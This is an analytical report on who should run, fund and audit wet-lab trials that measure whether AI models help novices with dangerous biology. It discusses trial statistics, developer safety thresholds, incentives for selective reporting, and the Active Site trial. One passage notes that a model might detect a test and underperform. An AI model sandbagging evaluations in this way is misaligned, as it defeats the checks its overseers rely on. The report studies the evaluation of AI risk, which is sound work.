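# Who should run, fund and check physical-world trials of AI uplift in dangerous capabilities

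## What a physical-world uplift trial measures and when one is needed

An uplift study measures how much more people can achieve with help from an AI system than with other resources, usually the internet. In most uplift studies, participants answer questions or draft plans at a desk, with or without a chatbot. In a physical-world trial, participants do the actual work at a laboratory bench or with other real equipment, and researchers record who succeeds. A wet-lab trial is a physical-world trial of biological work.

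These trials address the worry that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could help people make weapons. The models can explain a great deal of published biology and chemistry, so someone who wants to make a biological weapon but lacks the training might get from a model what would otherwise take years of study or a knowledgeable accomplice. The few companies that build the most capable models also have much of what a trial requires, including early access, technical staff and money. But an alarming result could delay a company's product or make it more expensive to run, so asking what a trial can show also means asking who should run it, pay for it and check it.

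### One result, three numbers

Every uplift figure compares participants randomly assigned to work with the AI against a control arm that works without it. Random assignment makes the two arms alike on average in skill, diligence and everything else, so the AI is the likely cause of any gap larger than chance would produce. The AI arm's success rate alone is little evidence of uplift, because some of those participants would have succeeded with a search engine and a few videos.

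Researchers can express the gap in several ways, and the choice makes a surprising difference. Take an invented trial with 100 people in each arm and two tasks, one hard and one easier:

| Task | Control arm | AI arm | Absolute difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 1 succeeds | 3 succeed | 2 points | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Easier | 40 succeed | 70 succeed | 30 points | 1.75 | 3.5 |

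The absolute difference is one success rate minus the other, and the risk ratio is one rate divided by the other. The odds ratio is one group's odds of success (successes divided by failures) divided by the other's. On the easier task, it is (70/30) / (40/60) = 3.5.

AI tripled the number of successes on the hard task, but 97 of the 100 people with AI still failed, and a gap of two people could easily be due to chance. The odds ratios for the two tasks are similar, although AI added two successes on the hard task and thirty on the other. When success is rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. When success is common, the odds ratio is much larger, and a reader who takes it to mean "times as likely" will overestimate the effect. Odds ratios are often reported because the standard statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes produce them directly.

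The absolute difference in success rates is the easiest measure to interpret when judging danger, because multiplying it by the number of people who might try gives the number of extra successes. But it depends heavily on how hard the task was and who took part, so researchers should publish the raw counts and let readers calculate whichever measure they want.

### Stand-ins for the dangerous thing

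Because no responsible evaluator would have participants make a dangerous pathogen, trials use harmless proxy tasks that require the same skills, such as keeping cells alive in culture. The work often takes place in a biosafety level 2 laboratory. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, to 4, for the deadliest pathogens. At level 2, which covers agents of moderate hazard, the laboratory restricts entry, staff wear protective clothing, and any step that might throw up droplets happens inside a ventilated cabinet. The largest public trial, run by the research organisation Active Site, used proxy tasks in a level 2 laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among its 153 novices, there was no significant difference in how many completed the core sequence of tasks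 with and without LLM assistance.

A trial can measure uplift in novices or in experts. Novice uplift is the gain for people with little training, who are numerous but start a long way from being able to do harm. Expert uplift is the gain for people with laboratory experience, who are fewer but start much closer. A novice trial can count how many participants finish the tasks. Experts finish ordinary tasks without help, so an expert trial needs harder tasks or has to measure time saved and quality of work. A null result in novices therefore doesn't show whether AI helps experts. In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also builds tests of AI models, the author guesses that the first offenders will be people who were almost capable already and "merely got a little extra help". The public laboratory trials so far have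 enrolled novices.

### What a capability threshold sets off

Developers care about uplift partly because they have made promises about capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The upper one concerns novel weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle.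 Anthropic revised the wording of the upper threshold in May.

At the lower threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include automated filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for vetted users, a continual search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and security against theft of the model. At the upper threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses, and to brief policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the first version in this series, lists the ASL-3 protections among the commitments Anthropic makes regardless of what its competitors do. The policy also recommends tougher measures for the whole industry, such as security that would hold against well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic does not commit to adopting them alone.

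The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, uses two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. For biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The framework may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was in preparation. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on September 1, when it gave a model its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, in *Path to Astra*.

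These thresholds make trials hard to design for two reasons. Anthropic states that it cannot "presently give highly specific advance detail on what evaluations" will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and words like "significantly" and "meaningful" do not specify a success rate. Even when a trial produces a clear result, the company can still dispute whether the model has crossed the threshold.

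The second difficulty is that a trial's control arm doesn't match the baseline in either company's definition. OpenAI defines High by comparison with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic defines its upper threshold by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The control arm has today's internet without AI. Today's internet is probably more helpful than that of 2021, so a trial would tend to understate uplift by OpenAI's definition. It would tend to overstate uplift by Anthropic's, because the control arm lacks even the 2023 models. These errors may be small, but nobody has measured them.

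### Why benchmarks stopped settling the question

Laboratory trials are expensive, and for a while developers had a cheaper alternative in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or computer tasks that researchers use to score a model without human participants. SecureBio puts the cost of developing a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for an uplift study large enough to detect a real effect. Running an existing benchmark on each new model costs far less.

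Benchmarks were so useful for safety because a low score let developers rule out a danger. If a model cannot answer questions about a technique even when researchers prompt it well and give it good tools, it is unlikely to coach anyone through that technique. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge in some form, but not that a beginner could extract it and act on it.

A low benchmark score is a cheap way to rule out danger, but low scores are now rare because models outscore experts on most biology benchmarks. On a 2025 test of virology troubleshooting, the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on questions within their own specialities. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 0.492 and experts scored 0.325. Those models date from the first half of 2025, and developers have since released far stronger ones. New, harder benchmarks help for a few model generations.

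High scores are hard to interpret because some answers may have leaked into the training data, and the questions may have little to do with what stops people in real laboratories. A score can also be too low if the testers prompted the model badly or if the model detected the test and underperformed. In September, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduced a long review that focuses mainly on the gap between such scores and real-world risk.

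Testing people as they use AI models can narrow that distance without a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) took this approach and provides the strongest evidence of novice uplift from outside a laboratory. SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations for AI models, ran the study. They gave 57 biology novices problems from eight biology-related benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In one condition, participants could use several leading models from mid-2025 side by side. In the other, they had ordinary web search with the AI features turned off.

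Novices with AI were reportedly 4.16 times as accurate as controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is roughly 3.4 times as high, or an increase of about 12 percentage points. All of these figures describe a large effect, but readers who see only the odds ratio will overestimate it, and those who see only the percentage-point increase may underestimate it.

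Novices with AI beat the controls on seven of the eight benchmarks, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. But on most benchmarks they did worse than the models alone. On the molecular biology test, for example, novices with AI scored 0.253, while the models alone scored 0.492. Novices left much of the available help unused, which suggests that uplift could grow as users get more practised, even if the models don't improve. About 90% of participants with AI showed no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards.

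The study has weaknesses. The data for six of the eight benchmarks came from only ten people, none with a science background, who alternated between conditions on a fixed schedule instead of being assigned at random. Some participants had experience in testing or prompting language models, which the average novice lacks. On the one benchmark where AI made no significant difference, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper at the start, and they suspect this removed the part of the task where AI helps most. These weaknesses seem unlikely to eliminate an effect of that size. But every task was done on a screen, and Zhang and colleagues call the step from there to the wet lab "an urgent open question".

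### The dispute over hands-on skill

Whether results from desk studies carry over to the laboratory depends largely on tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down because it comes from practice. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill, including muscle memory and sense memory, comes from hands-on mentorship, which no amount of reading can replace. If that is right, a model trained mainly on text can greatly raise test scores while barely improving laboratory success.

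*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and four other SecureBio scientists, 2026) objects that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to run a whole protocol in order, and years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. It also cites the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition in engineering organisms.

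Those numbers show that ordinary people can learn the skills. They show less about a person working alone, since degree students and competition teams have teachers, equipment and each other, which is roughly Olvera's point. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, since neither claims that expert judgement comes quickly. They disagree about whether the easiest route to serious harm requires that judgement. Jia and colleagues hold that the simplest route takes only foundational skills. Most of their argument depends on this claim, and a full public demonstration of it would be an information hazard, meaning that the publication could itself help someone do harm.

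Better evidence came in November 2026 from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the Active Site trial by SecureBio and the research institute RAND. It used the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to examine a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right materials and method for a later procedure. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI arm as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that the others lacked hands-on skill. The notebooks showed that many had ordered the right materials along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had gone into their final attempt with a plan that could work, so the success rate among them was 41%, about double the 21% that the original count implies.

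The 41% probably overstates the benefit of a sound plan, because people who arrived at one may also have been more careful workers. And 17 of the 29 failed despite having a workable plan, so bad advice at that step cannot explain every failure. Still, the finding implies that some failures were due to the models' advice rather than the novices' manual skill, and models improve faster than manual skill does. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. However, much of the case against the tacit-knowledge barrier comes from a single organisation.

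If wrong advice held the novices back, the same trial with current models should show a clearly larger gap between the arms. If a lack of manual skill held them back, the gap should stay small however good the advice becomes. A new trial could show which explanation is right, but more benchmark scores will not.

As a rough guide, a developer can skip a trial if its model does badly on well-run benchmarks. It can also skip the trial for a given threshold if it already treats the model as past that threshold and has the safeguards running. A trial is needed when a model scores like an expert and someone wants to rely on the claim that users still could not do the work, whether to release the model with lighter safeguards, to publish its weights so that anyone can copy and alter it, or to say that it falls short of the next threshold. In biology, as SecureBio stresses, wrongly clearing a model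 does far more harm than a false alarm, so the safeguards should not have to wait for the trial's result.

### Beyond biology

Nearly all the public evidence from physical trials is biological. It comes from the Active Site trial, a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and a few other small exercises. There appear to be no public physical-world trials for chemical or nuclear weapons. For chemical weapons, the public material consists mostly of question sets and developers' tests of their own models. For nuclear weapons, much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test its models, but few details are public. Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds for chemical and biological weapons together, so a laboratory result about cells and viruses can be used to judge chemical risk, even though chemistry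 involves different materials, hazards and manual skills.

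## Why competing developers run too few trials and report them selectively

A new laboratory trial with current models would help settle the dispute over hands-on skill. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for a company that builds frontier models, yet public trials remain rare. Part of the reason is that they are hard to staff. In an essay published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, one of the Active Site organisers recalls that the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work. The essay argues that a shortage of people who can run such studies well, especially the operations side, limits the field more than a shortage of money does.

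That may be so, but large companies usually find people for work they badly want done. Several features of the market give a developer reason to avoid a trial, or to want one only if the result is reassuring. These incentives are clearer than the evidence that developers act on them, partly because a company's decision not to run a trial leaves no public trace.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

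Frontier models are similar enough that a trial of one is informative about the rest. Their developers train them on much of the same published biology, and rivals tend to match each other's scores within months. Including several models in one trial is also cheap because, as the METR essay points out, most of the costs are fixed and organisers can easily add another model once they have recruited participants.

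A published result is therefore what economists call a public good, something people can use whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a $1.9 million trial would be worth $0.8 million to each of five developers, perhaps because it would help them target their safeguards. The table shows what happens if some of them split the cost and publish the result.

| Developers paying | Share each pays | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
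| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1.90m | −$1.10m | $0.80m |
| 2 | $0.95m | −$0.15m | $0.80m |
| 3 | $0.63m | $0.17m | $0.80m |
| 4 | $0.48m | $0.33m | $0.80m |
| 5 | $0.38m | $0.42m | none left |

The five developers would together gain $4 million from a trial that costs less than half as much, but a developer that pays for it alone would lose $1.1 million. Each does best if at least three of the others pay and it doesn't, so if all five wait for that to happen, no trial is run.

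A binding agreement could get the trial funded even if each developer acts only in its own interest. If two developers commit to paying on condition that a third joins them, the third gains by joining, because otherwise the trial won't happen. The example leaves out the value of the result to governments and the public, which could be far more than $4 million and which no developer has a commercial reason to count.

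But free riding is only a limited explanation. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1.9 million, the price of the trial, every 20 minutes. A developer that size would decline to pay only if it put almost no value on the result or expected the trial to have other downsides.

### What a week of waiting costs

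One of those costs is the revenue lost while a new model is held back. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $960 million a week. It would lose only part of that, because customers would keep paying for the old model. The loss depends on how much of the company's revenue the new model would add, which outsiders don't know, so the table shows the loss under three assumptions.

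| Share of revenue due to the new model | Revenue lost in one week | Revenue lost in eight weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $10m | $77m |
| 5% | $48m | $385m |
| 10% | $96m | $769m |

If the new model adds 5% to revenue, a week of delay costs about 25 times as much as the trial. The two costs are equal if it adds 0.2%. The last column covers only the eight weeks that the Active Site participants spent on their tasks, not the months of design, ethics approval and recruitment that came before.

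The actual loss could be smaller than these figures, since revenue isn't profit and some customers would buy later, or larger, since customers who move to a rival during the wait may not come back. Rivals release new models quickly. According to the METR essay, developers typically launch a model between a few days and a few weeks after training ends, and four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running.

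There is some direct evidence that time pressure affects the depth of testing. In October 2024 Anthropic relaxed one of the triggers for a comprehensive assessment of its models, from three months' worth of accumulated improvements to six. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. A wet-lab trial would have been hard to fit into either interval.

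Developers sometimes accept delay. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI said the decision put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to the others.

The cost of delay is a good explanation for why developers don't make a release wait for a laboratory trial. But trials of models already on sale don't delay a release, and there are still very few of them. The likely consequences of the result better explain that shortage.

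### Good news and bad news

A null result is useful to a developer. The Active Site result surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters who had made predictions, and the METR essay reports that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of current risk. Any company selling a model of that generation could cite the trial as evidence that critics had exaggerated the danger.

A positive result costs the developer money. It can hold up a launch, as a High rating does under OpenAI's framework, and it can require safeguards that are expensive to run. When OpenAI's Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the company introduced monitoring that added about 20% in computing overhead, Constantin reported. Biology filters also make a model less useful to scientists when they refuse legitimate questions. And a published finding that a model helps beginners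 with dangerous work gives regulators a reason to act and future plaintiffs evidence to cite.

An invented example shows how this affects the decision to run a trial. Suppose a developer sees a 30% chance of a positive result. A null result would bring it $5 million in favourable publicity, and a positive one would cost it $50 million. If it must publish whatever it finds, the trial is worth 0.7 × $5 million − 0.3 × $50 million, an expected loss of $11.5 million before the cost of the trial itself. If it can withhold a positive result and carry on as before, the expected benefit is $3.5 million, which exceeds the trial's $1.9 million cost.

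So a company that is free to withhold results may run a trial it would otherwise avoid, but the public then hears only the reassuring results. A company that follows its own safety policy has less freedom, because it must add safeguards after a worrying finding even if it never publishes it. The company then has a reason to avoid making such a finding, since that is the only way to avoid the safeguards without breaking the policy.

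A developer can also run a trial that is unlikely to find anything. With too few participants, or tasks so hard that hardly anyone finishes in either arm, even a substantial effect may fail to reach statistical significance. SecureBio warns that people may read such a result as "no risk" when the design could not have detected the risk. This can happen without anyone falsifying data, and a company that wrote its own pass rule could pass because its design was weak.

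It is hard to establish whether developers behave this way. SecureBio says only that it is easy to imagine a company suppressing its model's performance on a test of dangerous capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that when developers give outside assessors access to confidential information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Developers therefore have the means to report selectively, but that doesn't show that they do.

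OpenAI itself announced Astra's Critical rating, which is evidence against this argument. If the argument is right, we would expect a company to hide such a finding. But cybersecurity may be a special case. A model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems is valuable to the people who defend those systems, so the announcement was partly an advertisement. A finding that a model can help beginners grow viruses has much less commercial appeal.

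### Why silence doesn't give the game away

In theory, selective reporting should defeat itself. If a company publishes only its good results, outsiders should learn to treat its silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each formalized this argument in a 1981 paper, for a seller who knows a product's quality and can withhold evidence about it but cannot fake it.

Imagine five developers with verified risk scores of 1 (safest), 2, 3, 4 and 5, and no law requiring them to publish. If none of them publishes, outsiders assume each has the average score, 3. The developer with a score of 1 does better by publishing. Outsiders then know that the remaining four average 3.5, so the developer with a score of 2 publishes as well. That raises the average of the silent group to 4, and the developer with a score of 3 follows. The developer with a score of 4 publishes next, to avoid being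 taken for a 4.5. Only the riskiest developer is left, and outsiders can infer its score even if it doesn't publish.

The argument depends on outsiders knowing that every developer has a score. Steven Shavell dropped that assumption in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994). In his model, obtaining information costs some parties more than others, and outsiders can't observe how much each would have to pay. Some parties are silent because they never obtained the information, and outsiders can't distinguish them from parties withholding bad news.

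How well developers can hide bad results depends on how common testing is. Suppose that 50 out of 100 models give dangerous uplift and, for simplicity, that trials are always right. Developers test some of the models, chosen without regard to risk, and publish only the reassuring results.

| Models tested | Reassuring results published | Models with no published result | Share of those that are dangerous |
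| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 95 | 53% |
| 40 | 20 | 80 | 63% |
| 90 | 45 | 55 | 91% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

When developers test every model, publishing nothing looks as bad as publishing a bad result. When they test one in ten, publishing nothing raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous only from 50% to 53%, while publishing a bad result would raise it to 100%. Wet-lab trials are so rare that they are close to the top row. Benchmarks are nearer the bottom, because everyone knows that they are cheap and that developers run them, so a company that suddenly stopped reporting its biology scores would attract questions.

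Free riding and the cost of delay keep trials rare, and because trials are rare, a developer can conceal one with little penalty. Brundage and colleagues note that the public information on AI assessments rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. No case of a developer concealing a laboratory trial seems to have become public, but several could have happened without outsiders knowing.

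Requiring companies to publish every result they have, the obvious remedy for selective reporting, can discourage them from testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, shows this in a model where the test is free and buyers can't see whether the seller has run it. With no duty to disclose, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested the product and disliked the result, so sellers test and publish. Once the law makes sellers disclose any result they have, a silent seller can credibly claim not to have tested, and some sellers may then prefer not to test. In the earlier example, a duty to publish likewise gave the developer a reason to avoid a trial that was otherwise worth running. A duty to publish therefore works best alongside a duty to test, or at least a public record of which trials have begun.

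### When the developer already assumes the worst

Some developers have a more respectable reason for not running a trial: they apply safeguards as a precaution, without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that it did. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the High threshold for biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

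A test is worth paying for only if some result would change what the company does. If a developer's safeguards are already running, a positive result in a novice trial would change very little and would mostly produce an alarming headline. A null result might in principle let the company loosen its filters and win back frustrated biologists. But the company would probably be selling a newer model by the time the result came out, and loosening protections against biological weapons because of one null result would look reckless.

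It is still safer by default to act before the evidence is in, because a false alarm does far less harm than wrongly clearing a model. Safeguards also take time to build. The METR essay estimates that recent filters for chemical and biological weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. It recommends deploying safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, so that developers can refine them and reduce wrongful refusals. Almost anyone worried about biological weapons would prefer a developer with safeguards and no trial to one with a trial and no safeguards.

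But other people needed the information that the trial would have produced. A company's precautions protect the public only from its own model. A government deciding whether to require safeguards of every developer can't learn much from two cautious companies having adopted them without proof. Neither can a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, since filters on a company's own servers do nothing once anyone can run the model elsewhere.

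A developer that treats its model as past the lower threshold still has to decide whether the model has passed an upper one, meaning that it could help a skilled team create something new. A cautious developer would learn most from trials of this question, because the results could change its plans. But these trials are the hardest to run, and nobody yet knows how to run them well. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and according to the METR essay, success is harder to define in original research than in established procedures.

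### Clauses about competitors

Safety policies are supposed to tie a developer's safeguards to its trial results. Several also let the developer take rivals' actions into account, which makes the safeguards depend less on the results.

When OpenAI introduced the current version of its framework in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would do this only if it first rigorously confirmed that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. The rewrite of the framework that OpenAI announced in August 2026 could change or remove the clause.

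Anthropic instead promises less in the first place. Version 3.4 of its policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, has no clause that simply lets it drop a protection when a rival does. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did. Anthropic now describes this as a "collective action problem", because if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. It gives this as its reason for separating its unconditional commitments, such as the ASL-3 protections, from its recommendations for the whole industry.

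Some of Anthropic's other commitments, covering models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, depend explicitly on its competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their level of protection, again delaying if necessary. Neither commitment applies in the more likely case that some competitors are careful and others aren't, or that nobody can tell. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances.

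The policy does make it harder for the company to use competitors as an excuse. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small, it must publish a comparison with competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must both approve. GovAI sees the company's regular risk reports as a way to signal that the industry's overall risk has become unacceptable. Such a signal would be useful, but it wouldn't prevent any developer from going ahead.

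These provisions are defensible, because the public may be better off with a weaker promise that a company will keep than a stronger one it would abandon under pressure. The danger is that every developer can use this reasoning at once, each citing the others as justification.

These clauses have a mixed effect on trials. A developer that can point to a careless rival has less to fear from a positive result, which makes it more willing to run a trial and less likely to change anything afterwards. The clauses also make evidence about other companies' models useful. OpenAI can't rigorously confirm that a rival's system is high-risk without testing it or relying on someone who has. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors takes effect only when it has strong evidence about all of them, so the promise requires nothing of Anthropic while such evidence is scarce.

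### Reasons to test and publish anyway

Developers also have commercial reasons to be candid. Brundage and colleagues argue that users, investors and insurers need reliable ways to check that a company's safeguards exist, and that credible scrutiny would make people more confident about adopting AI. A company that has published bad news about its own models is also more believable when it publishes good news. But this credibility builds slowly, while an alarming result harms the company immediately.

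Liability can both discourage and encourage trials. If a trial revealed a danger and the company ignored it, the results would be damaging evidence in court, so a cautious lawyer might advise against running the trial. But a company whose own policy names biological weapons as a catastrophic risk would struggle to explain why it never tested for that risk. Which incentive is stronger depends on what the law requires, and a legal duty to test would make a large difference.

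Employees make secrets harder to keep. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of its staff, accepts anonymous reports that it has broken its policy, and says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. A laboratory trial is also hard to conceal because it needs many people from outside the company. Everyone who took part in the Active Site trial knew it was taking place, even if they didn't know how it would turn out. If word gets out that a trial took place, outsiders can again draw conclusions from the company's silence about the result. Confidentiality agreements can keep word from getting out, which is a reason to ask what participants and contractors have signed.

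Developers have paid for joint work before, too. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The fund was for AI safety research in general, but it would have covered about five trials at Active Site's price. Developers have also begun to let outsiders in. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, describes a pilot in which four organisations work inside the company under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Two weeks later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for the industry.

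These are real concessions that a company concerned only with avoiding bad news would not have made, but none of them is a commitment to a physical-world trial. The embedded assessors are examining alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The proposed standards would start with how well people can monitor a model, and the threshold is still undecided.

Joint funding also solves only part of the problem. If five developers contribute to one fund, none can leave the others to pay. But because their models are similar, a positive result for one would cast suspicion on all five, so they would all prefer a null result. A fund that let its contributors choose the tasks or delay publication could produce more trials without making them any more trustworthy than a single company's.

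## One trial from start to finish

From June 26 to August 22, 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public trial so far, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. An industry body helped pay for it and had a representative on the board that decided whether to publish the result, but the trial also had strong protections against anyone steering the outcome. Hong and colleagues' paper describes the trial in enough detail for outsiders to check most of the decisions, including some that look awkward.

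### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About 81% were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. On a survey of laboratory experience scored from 0 to 30, the median was 3 in one arm and 4 in the other. The participants had little laboratory experience, but many knew some biology, so they were probably more capable than a randomly chosen member of the public.

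Everyone took safety training and a four-hour course on using large language models before the organisers split them into a control arm of 76 and an AI arm of 77, so the course could not account for a difference between the arms. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in all, and earned an hourly wage plus a bonus for finishing the programme.

There were five proxy tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately with a pipette, as a warm-up
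- keeping human cells alive and growing
- assembling pieces of DNA, known as molecular cloning
- producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate on its own
- measuring the amount of a particular RNA in a sample

The middle three were the core tasks. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out what the equipment did, and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked and work on several tasks at once, but they could attempt virus production only after they had succeeded at growing cells.

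Staff supplied the materials for each task, so nobody had to use the product of one task in the next. Participants could therefore complete all three core tasks without combining them into one project, buying supplies or setting up a laboratory. This made the trial easier than a real attempt, but it was also harder in some ways, because participants had only eight weeks and were not allowed to study at home or ask anyone for help.

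The control arm could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. Software blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. In exit surveys, four of the 76 admitted to using AI at some point, and another seven gave no answer. Leaving out the four who admitted it did not change the conclusions.

The AI arm had all of this plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters (classifiers) switched off. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The organisers added GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the end. The trial therefore measured the effect of a changing set of models, and we can't tell from it which of them helped most.

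### The comparisons planned in advance

The primary outcome, which the organisers had named in advance as the main test, was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI arm and five in the control arm succeeded at all three. The table shows this result and the results for the individual tasks. Each P value is the probability of a gap at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference.

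| Outcome | Control arm | AI arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
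| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The interval for the primary outcome is wide enough to include both AI cutting the success rate to a quarter and AI multiplying it by 2.6. The organisers had sized the trial for much higher success rates, and with nine successes in total there was little to compare.

The absolute difference is more informative than the risk ratio, which doesn't show how many successes the models could have added. Its interval runs from 9.9 percentage points in the control arm's favour to 6.9 points in the AI arm's favour. So under these conditions, mid-2025 models probably added no more than about seven successes per hundred novices.

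The trial also showed what novices can do without AI. More than half of the controls learned to grow human cells from the internet alone, many more than the organisers had expected. Many people had thought novices needed a mentor to learn this skill. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, writes in the METR (2026) essay that novices' ability without AI had been a major point of disagreement, and that having a baseline will make any larger uplift in a future trial easier to interpret.

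Cell culture is also where AI came closest to making a clear difference. The gap was 13.6 percentage points, just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025), but I would not rely heavily on that subgroup result.

People who keep turning up for eight weeks may differ from those who drop out, so leaving out the dropouts gives up some of the protection of random assignment. Hong and colleagues also made no correction for testing several outcomes, because they considered each task a distinct skill. Their tests were one-sided, meaning they looked only for a benefit from AI. An ordinary two-sided test would double that P value to about 0.05.

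The arms weren't perfectly matched either. Twelve people in the AI arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, against three in the control arm. Chance can easily produce an imbalance like that, and it probably mattered little because prior biology experience did not predict success at cell culture.

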